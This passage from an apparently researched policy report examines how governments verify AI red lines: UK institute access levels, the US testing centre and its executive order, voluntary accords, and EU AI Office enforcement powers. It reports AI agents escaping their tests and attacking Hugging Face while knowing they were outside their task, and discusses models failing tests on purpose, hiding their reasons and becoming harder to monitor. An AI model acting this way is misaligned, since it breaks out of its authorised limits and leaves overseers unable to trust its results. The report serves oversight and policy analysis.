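| Reported 24 September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI | A US official, a British official and one other person, all unnamed |
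| Reported 11 October | The US government reverses the request | The Telegraph |
| October | AISI tests Gemini 4 Argon | The AI minister |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the restriction may have lasted longer. AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days when the Telegraph reported, and Narayan did not say whether it had since received the model. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. In January, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) had declined to say which companies gave AISI early access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Under that policy, if AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, kept a problem confidential or never received the model.

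### What each level of access can establish

Access to a model can take several forms, including black-box access, in which a tester can only send requests and read the answers. AISI's first published evaluation, in 2024, used models that were already public. By September 2025, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, AISI was describing "deep system access" provided by developers. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they were voluntarily working with AISI and its American counterpart to test and strengthen their safeguards.

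Each level of access in the table adds to the ones above it.

| What the tester gets | Claim about a red line that the tester can check | What the tester still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The public version breaks a rule on behaviour, or its safeguards fail | What the model could do without safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | The model has reached a capability threshold, such as taking over a network | Whether a failure was genuine |
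| Reasoning traces | The model recognised the test, or knew it was breaking a rule | Whether the model left out its real reasons |
| Fine-tuning | The model lacks an ability even after some extra training | Whether better training would bring it out |
| Weights | A thief with the model's files could use them for a prohibited purpose | What else the company is building |
| Internal models and records | An unreleased model has crossed a line, or AI has sped up the company's research past a threshold | Whether the company left anything out |

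Safeguards can hide a strong ability almost completely. Suppose a model can do a harmful task in half of its attempts, but its safeguards block 99 per cent of requests. A tester with ordinary access would then see a success rate of only 0.5 per cent, and the chance of seeing no success in 100 tries would be

$$0.995^{100}\approx 0.61$$

With the safeguards off, ten tries would produce at least one success 99.9 per cent of the time. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Google giving a version without safeguards to selected security experts, so developers can no longer easily argue that such a version is too dangerous to share with anyone outside the company.

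Reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working through a problem, can help explain a result. In the Hugging Face attack, the traces showed that some agents knew they were acting outside their task. If a model fails a test and wrote in its trace that it was failing on purpose, the tester knows not to treat the failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability. A trace with nothing suspicious is weaker evidence, because the model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

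Fine-tuning is a stronger check on a claim that a model lacks an ability. The tester trains the model a little further on examples of a task, which may bring out a skill that the model had learned not to use. The extra training could also teach the model a new skill, so the tester can give the same training to a weaker model for comparison. If only the stronger model then succeeds, it probably had much of the skill already. This check matters most for models with open weights, because anyone can download and fine-tune them.

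An institute with its own copy of the weights could test a model without the developer watching. When AISI tests a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions, and could later train a model to refuse them. A copy also lets researchers study the model's internal workings. It also helps show that the model a company released is the one the institute tested. This matters because checkpoints of the same model can perform differently, as AISI's results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview did within weeks. The institute could compute a hash of its copy, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the hash of the released model. It would still need to inspect the company's servers to know that they were running that model. Holding the weights would also make the institute a target for thieves, so it would need much better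 security than it needs for ordinary queries.

Even with the weights of every public model, an institute would miss models that a company uses only internally. The Beijing lines on self-improvement and cyberattack apply to any AI system, released or not, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Testing before release doesn't cover a model the company has no plan to release. To check these lines, an institute would need a list of the company's most capable models, access to each, and enough records to confirm that the list was complete.

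The time allowed for a test also matters. A week of full access would be long enough for hundreds of cyber runs, if the developer supplied enough computing power, but far too short for a laboratory trial.

### Why developers cooperate without a law

AISI's director said in March 2025 that developers share unreleased models because they want to know about dangers in their software (Hersey 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). This is believable because most companies would welcome expert help with vulnerabilities, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has identified dozens through testing before release. A developer may also be more willing to show an unfinished model to a research institute than to a regulator that could fine it.

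Voluntary agreements can also adapt quickly. AISI can replace a test as soon as models become too capable for it, whereas a law that named specific tests could be out of date before it took effect. In 2025, AISI obtained deep system access without any legal power to demand it. If Parliament had listed the required access in law a year earlier, it might well have asked for less, and companies might have supplied only what was on the list.

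A company gains when AISI finds a flaw that can be fixed before launch, but it may lose a great deal if AISI finds that the model has crossed a red line and shouldn't launch at all. The company therefore has least reason to share a model when it suspects this, and even one that shares most of its models could hold back the most worrying one. AISI also needs each developer's goodwill to get its next model, which gives AISI a reason to soften its public criticism. METR admitted to something similar in its report on OpenAI's agents. Events in September showed that access can also depend on the developer's home government.

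### What a British statute could reach

eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation. AISI said in October that it does not seek to mandate requirements. Its reluctance is understandable, since developers might be more guarded with researchers who were also inspectors. Parliament could avoid this problem by giving the legal power to a separate regulator and leaving the technical work to AISI.

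A British law would be harder to apply to companies based abroad. Parliament could require testing before a model is sold in Britain and fine companies that didn't comply. It could also require their British offices to keep certain records and hand them over. The government could refuse to buy models that AISI had not tested. The effect of these measures would depend on how much the British market was worth to the company. A developer that found the conditions too burdensome could launch late in Britain or not at all, and much of the loss would fall on British customers.

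Such a law might have helped in September, because the White House reportedly made a request, not an order. According to enikos.gr, the companies had to choose between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the Trump administration. A legal duty in Britain would have given them a good reason to decline the request, at least for models they wanted to sell there. It would have helped much less against the binding US restrictions of June, because a company that can't obey both governments will probably obey the one where it has its headquarters and most of its staff.

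It would also have been little use for Mythos 5.1, because a rule about models on sale in Britain doesn't cover one that Anthropic offered only to US organisations. Nor does it cover models that a company uses only inside its American offices. Britain could try to require information about such models as a condition of selling the company's other models, but a developer might reasonably object that this gave a foreign government access to its most valuable secrets.

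A narrower duty seems more practical. The law could require companies that sell advanced models in Britain to report serious incidents, keep specified logs and give AISI a version without safeguards by the day of release. This would not replace early access, which could stay voluntary, because AISI would receive that version only at launch. But the institute would no longer need a company's goodwill to test the underlying capabilities of a model already on sale. The main risk is that companies would provide only the legal minimum.

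### Work that does not depend on early access

AISI can run some of its most useful tests without anyone's permission. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, so AISI can run that model on its own computers, switch off refusals through fine-tuning and repeat a test as often as it likes. But it can only do this once the weights are public, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. With closed models, a finding after release can still lead the developer to improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

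Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should do more than test models before release. It could help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems, with Inspect, its free evaluation software, as a common standard. Institutes and evaluators in several countries already use Inspect. AISI could also help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that meet them. This would take AISI beyond its current remit, so ministers would have to approve it.

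They also want more research into verification and into ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, in partnership with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. Such methods could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it had a detailed record of an attack but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. This research would help verify compliance with limits on behaviour even if AISI had no further access to unreleased models.

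The two writers warn against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly, and they don't want the institute to become a research funder, although it already provides or arranges over £15 million in grants. Certified private firms could take over some routine testing. They would still need developers to give them access to their models, and a developer that can refuse a government institute could refuse a private firm more easily.

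## The US centre: halted reports and questions of independence

Most of the developers that could refuse AISI a model are American, so the US government has a better chance than any other of seeing their work early. Its testing centre, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, has had agreements with leading developers since the Biden administration. But the centre is much smaller than AISI and has no permanent director. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments. The centre may be able to detect that a developer has crossed a red line, but it would have trouble convincing anyone else.

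### Early agreements and a published test

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, describes helping to set up the centre in 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute, with a consortium of more than 200 organisations that worked on subjects such as biodefence and child safety. Taylor considers the consortium a success but thinks the government should have placed its evaluators inside the developers. The small team had neither the money nor the access to work there. At the start of President Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

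NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every leading developer. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the administration later widened these partnerships to let the centre examine unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A tester needs this kind of access to check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

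The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI, from July 2026, gives some idea of its technical standard. The testers used AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, so readers can compare the results with those of earlier tests. Kimi K3 took over the network in one of ten runs, compared with seven for the best American model and six for the next. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the first about 2 per cent of the time, and one as wide as the second about 6 per cent (Fisher's exact test). The assessment is therefore good evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the best American model, and slightly weaker evidence that it was behind the next.

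The centre's methods were sound and comparable to AISI's, and it was open about the network's limitations. But it did not name the two American models it used for comparison, so although anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it again, outsiders cannot check the comparison.

### What $10 million a year allows

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers or laboratories. AISI has over 100 technical staff.

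The centre can still afford routine cyber tests. The 299 runs that could rule out a 1 per cent success rate on AISI's network would cost about a quarter of 1 per cent of the centre's budget. A biology trial large enough to show that a model gives novices little help would be much harder to fund, because participants' pay alone, about £1.7 million on the earlier assumptions, would take at least a sixth of the centre's annual budget. The centre can therefore test what a model does on a computer, but it would need extra money or another agency's help to test what people can do with it in a laboratory.

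OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It deserves credit for this, although it may also prefer a familiar civilian tester to security agencies that could delay its releases.

### The May agreements and the June order

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre new models before release so that government scientists could test them for security flaws. By the following Monday the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Reuters checked the site and confirmed the removal but could not establish the reason (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had told the centre to remove the page while they completed an executive order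 (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times). The removal does not show that the companies withdrew from the agreements.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary testing process, which works as follows:

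1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model in development reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model reaches it, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
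4. The developer and the government choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The agencies had to consult NIST when they designed this process, but the order does not mention the centre or list NIST among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult about a particular model. An earlier draft, from May, gave Commerce an even smaller role by leaving its Secretary out of the consultation chain, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

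The NSA's threshold is not a red line in the full sense, because a developer may still release a model that crosses it. Crossing it makes the model subject to a request for access, but the order explicitly rules out creating a mandatory licence. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could give decisive help with a biological weapon without reaching the threshold. Thirty days would also be too short for a laboratory trial like the one in 2025.

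The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies define covered models too narrowly. Although participation is voluntary, a developer might reasonably worry about refusing, because the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers for money, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would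 therefore be more independent of OpenAI than of the agency they were checking. A second group of experts with access to the classified tests would still be a clear improvement.

### Fewer reports and no permanent director

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to the Wall Street Journal story. The newspaper again relied on unnamed people, who said the centre was still testing models internally. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

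The US centre has not halted all its reports. The centre and AISI published the Kimi K3 assessment in July and updated it in August. In October the centre helped to produce the chemistry benchmark DualChem and issued guidance on agents that escape control. But it doesn't seem to have published an assessment of a named American model since June. This is the most important gap for checking red lines, since most of the leading developers are in the US.

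The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April a former Anthropic researcher took over, and within days the White House asked him to resign. The Journal's unnamed sources said some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. A director who can lose the job within days is poorly placed to defend an unwelcome finding.

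That autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The White House also seems to have gained more control over the centre's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there, based on an unnamed White House official. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The accounts differ on whether staff would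 move to the White House or only report to it, but together they make closer White House control likely.

### Thirty withheld records

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework, but did not publish it. Four days later Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch can now influence which companies release models and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The group is a party to the case, but its worry about favouritism does not depend on proof of abuse, because without published rules a company that loses a decision cannot tell whether officials treated its rivals the same way.

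On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 relevant records, which run to 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identifies as the record covering the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI developers naming the trusted partners that could have early access.

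The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also relies on exemptions for commercial secrets and internal deliberations. In September a White House spokesperson argued that the government need not publish something merely because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This suggested that the framework was unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the national security exemption, because that exemption applies to classified information. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of 6 November.

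The index shows that the process is in use. Its messages about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government began clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But neither the government nor a developer has to publish a result or say that a review took place.

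The November 2026 elections may make some of this public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both houses of Congress and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee could seek to examine the framework in private even if a court lets the government withhold it from the public.

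### Why a finding needs readers

A secret test can still help the government that runs it, for example by showing which of its networks need urgent repair. But a finding that a developer has crossed a red line usually has to persuade people outside that government. A rival developer may suspect that officials were lenient with a company they liked. A foreign government is unlikely to restrain its own developers on the strength of an American assurance it can't check, and the public has little reason to trust an unexplained official verdict more than a company's.

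Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried. With a small token budget, even Mythos Preview would have scored zero on The Last Ones. If the NSA announced only that a model was below its threshold, nobody outside the agency could tell whether it had tested the model thoroughly.

If an institute publishes only some of its findings, its silence becomes less informative. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has crossed a line. The institute's test detects 80 per cent of crossings and raises no false alarms, and the institute publishes a share *s* of the crossings it detects. If it publishes nothing about this model, the chance that the model has crossed the line is

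$$\frac{0.2\,(1-0.8s)}{0.2\,(1-0.8s)+0.8}$$

The chance is about 5 per cent if the institute always publishes such findings and 13 per cent if it publishes half of them. If it never publishes them, the chance is still 20 per cent, and outsiders have learned nothing from the test, even if the test was excellent.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing a test can help the people it is meant to guard against. Attackers could learn which model is best at breaking into a certain kind of system, or exploit a flaw that the testers found but nobody has fixed. A developer could train its model on the questions. The NSA may also have secret information about real attackers that would improve its tests.

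Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this question long ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them partly for that reason. He wants the centre to publish one set of evaluations alongside the classified ones. The comparison with cryptography is helpful but incomplete, because an encryption algorithm can be public as long as its key remains secret, whereas a test question loses its value once a model has memorised the answer. It therefore makes sense to publish some parts of a test and protect others.

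| Part of a cyber test | Should it be public? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold, described in words | Yes | Developers and outsiders can see what counts as a crossing |
| Number of runs, token budget and tools | Yes | Readers can judge how hard the testers tried |
| Success rate and margin of error | Yes, after a delay if companies need time to improve their defences | Readers can compare models |
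| Tasks and answers | No, but cleared outside reviewers should see them | Models could memorise them |
| Unrepaired flaws found during the test | Only after a repair | Attackers could use them |

In April, AISI published the number of runs, the token budget and the success rate for Mythos Preview, so a government tester can evidently release this much about a very capable model. If a threshold has to stay classified, the NSA could hash the document that defines it and publish the hash before testing starts. Cleared reviewers could later confirm that nobody had changed the threshold after seeing the score.

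### What closeness to the White House might bring

Some people quoted by the Associated Press think working closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. A White House official also said coordination problems with the Commerce Department were behind the planned move. These arguments are reasonable, because a test result is of little use if the people deciding how to respond never see it, and the centre's $10 million a year is little reason to leave it where it is.

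AISI has also moved closer to its head of government this year and has continued to publish, so an institute can do both. The American arrangement is more worrying because it comes with a reported order to stop publishing and the abrupt removal of a director. The centre could accept White House coordination and still be credible if its director had a fixed term and could publish findings without political approval.

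### The White House accord

Two voluntary substitutes for government testing appeared in September 2026. One of them, the White House accord, came on 29 September. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) lists its signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their AI systems work as the designers intended. They also promised to try to prevent their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".

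This promise resembles a red line on behaviour, but it differs from the rule against unauthorised break-ins. If a company designed a system to break into a network without permission, an auditor who checked only whether the system followed its designers' wishes would find nothing wrong.

Auditors also need an agreed way to examine AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for examining them even on a simple task such as booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent because one read its full record and the other checked only the result.

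The accord has no legal force. Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) and other September coverage reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force's stated job is to coordinate federal efforts and the government's dealings with companies and the public. As of 8 November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. Until it does, the public has no reliable way to know whether a company has appointed an auditor, what the auditor may inspect or what happens after a bad report.

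### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more ambitious promise earlier that month. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Taylor had argued in August that government evaluators should have worked this way from the start. He compares current tests to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when it is too late to find out which step failed.

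An evaluator inside a company could follow unreleased models and internal research, which a test just before release can't cover. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the value and limits of such access. A second visit let its staff discover the gap in their transcripts, but OpenAI could still remove confidential material from their report.

Little public evidence yet shows what the two pledges have led to. Anthropic has named outside organisations that tested Claude Opus 5.5, but testing a model before release is different from having permanent access to the company. The Associated Press notes that both companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their work. Evaluators would be more independent if they chose their own samples, could publish without the company's consent and were paid from a fund the company did not control. The company should also have to explain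 publicly any decision to remove them.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with a Republican colleague, would make NSA reviews compulsory and extend them to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a dangerous model could be released because the reviewer had too few staff to finish in time.

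## Checks required by law: the EU AI Office and US state audits

Reviews of new AI models are still voluntary in the United States, but in the European Union a developer that refuses one can be fined. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand records about general-purpose models on the EU market, meaning models that can do many different tasks, and to test the models itself. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of "systemic risks", large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. By early December the Office had sent several sets of questions, but the Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model.

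### What the Office can demand

The mildest power is over documents. Under the provision that Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces, the Commission can ask for the records that the AI Act obliges developers to keep, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. A developer that doesn't respond, or that gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

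Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can also test a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. For a systemic risk, the Office doesn't have to show that it has already tried asking for documents. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

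The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand source code, model weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests, which keeps the test questions secret. AISI has obtained deep access by agreement, but it has no legal right to demand any of this.

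If a test gives serious and well-founded grounds for concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

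None of these provisions bans a specific model ability. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Office can punish only a failure to do that or a refusal to cooperate. To prove that a developer has crossed a red line, the Office must first connect the line to one of those duties.

### From a first signal to a decision

Suppose a developer has told the Office that its new model can't take over a well-defended company network, but an employee believes it can. The employee could report this confidentially through the whistleblower tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on the model have a separate channel for complaints. The scientific panel could also raise an alert, or the developer might have to report an incident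 itself.

The Office could begin with a "structured dialogue", a discussion of the developer's tests and safeguards, or go straight to a formal request. For this model it would want the transcripts, the number of runs, the token budget and the tools. If testing had stopped at 10 million tokens while the success rate was still rising, the developer's negative result would be weak evidence, and the Office would have good reason to run its own test.

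To test a model, the Commission would issue a decision stating the purpose of the test, the access it needed and the deadline. It could appoint members of the scientific panel or choose other experts through an open call. The experts might turn off the model's safeguards and have it try to take over a defended network 50 times. If it succeeded in 20 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would be about 26 to 55 per cent, and nobody could reasonably deny that it had the ability.

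In an urgent case, the Commission could keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It would need initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Before fining the developer, it would have to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer would also get access to the evidence, with some limits to protect other companies' secrets.

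The 20 takeovers would not be enough for a fine, because the Commission must show that the developer broke a duty intentionally or negligently. A developer that tested its model badly, or hid a result showing the dangerous ability, could be fined. One that tested carefully but still missed the ability might only have to add safeguards. That seems fair to the developer, but it means the Office could prove that a model has a dangerous ability without proving an offence.

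The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or up to ten if its own requests restart that period (longer if the case goes to court). Its power to act quickly against a model on the market therefore matters much more for safety than the fine does.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

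The Code requires developers to state when they would consider a risk acceptable. For the main systemic risks, they must define measurable tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also allow a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, they have to act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model. These tiers are similar to the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks, and the companies still choose where to set them.

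Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Office is enforcing rules whose definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help an inspector, since a developer that stops testing after ten failures has made a choice about risk as well as a measurement. But two developers could fully disclose their choices and still apply very different limits.

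The Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, so the requirement is hard to enforce. An inspector can easily show that a developer has no risk model, but cannot easily show that an existing model is inadequate when experts disagree about the standard.

Developers must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They are also exempt if they searched early for suitable evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case they must take the extra uncertainty into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

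The first exemption is sensible for minor updates, but comparing each model only with an earlier one can hide a gradual rise in risk. The second exemption could reward a developer that offers evaluators such poor terms that nobody accepts, so the Office should ask to see those terms.

The Code suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is adequate for most risks and methods. That is ample for cyber tests but only half the length of the 2025 biology trial.

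Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but it doesn't specify that outsiders must carry them out. One of the Act's recitals lists "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, nevertheless described external testing as a requirement of the Act itself when she spoke to journalists in Lisbon in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The firm commitment to external testing comes from the Code, which has exemptions, so a developer that hasn't signed it can more easily argue that its own staff are enough.

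### Staff, contractors and scientific advice

Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for these two enforcement teams, one fewer than Soares' figures. Some of these people will be lawyers and policy staff, and the safety team is much smaller than AISI's technical staff of over 100. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would enlarge the two teams by about half, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

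The safety team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but no direct background in AI safety. This makes outside help more important, though it isn't a serious problem if his staff have that background.

In 2025 the EU AI Office opened a €9 million tender in six lots, covering risks including weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, reproduced in the European Commission's *artificial intelligence act*, asks contractors to run workshops that produce risk models and thresholds, and to build tests that stay private to the Commission. The Office could then test a model against thresholds that the developer didn't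 set, although the Act would not make them binding.

The research organisation FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its team will supply risk models, benchmarks and assessments of the leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. An average lot is worth €1.5 million, which would not cover payments to participants in a large biology trial. That is enough to write good tests for models, but finding out what people do with the models' answers would take much more money.

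The scientific panel has 60 independent experts in fields including advanced AI and technical auditing, serving two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Its alerts can start an evaluation, which gives scientists outside the Commission a way to press for one. But the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, so it has had little time to examine any model.

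### The first requests and what followed

The Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday.

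One set of questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company can ignore a simple request about an AI system, but can be fined for a misleading reply. If the request is about a general-purpose model, the company can also be fined for ignoring it.

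On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped from their tests. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO). Companies can't report what their agents did until they find out, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face breach ended to connect it to its own agents.

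According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked the companies how they had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. By then, 136 days had passed since agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which is almost long enough for the best models' cyber time horizon to double at the rate AISI estimated in February.

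In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not carried out an evaluation, issued an order or imposed a fine by then, so the deep access that the regulation provides for remains untested.

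The proceedings would be legally difficult, because the Act contains exemptions for research and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, than for the unreleased one. If the Commission loses the argument about research, its powers won't cover models that a company uses only internally. The companies might also object that the Commission couldn't impose fines until 2 August, after their agents broke out, although the duties already applied by then.

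### When an audit and a test disagree

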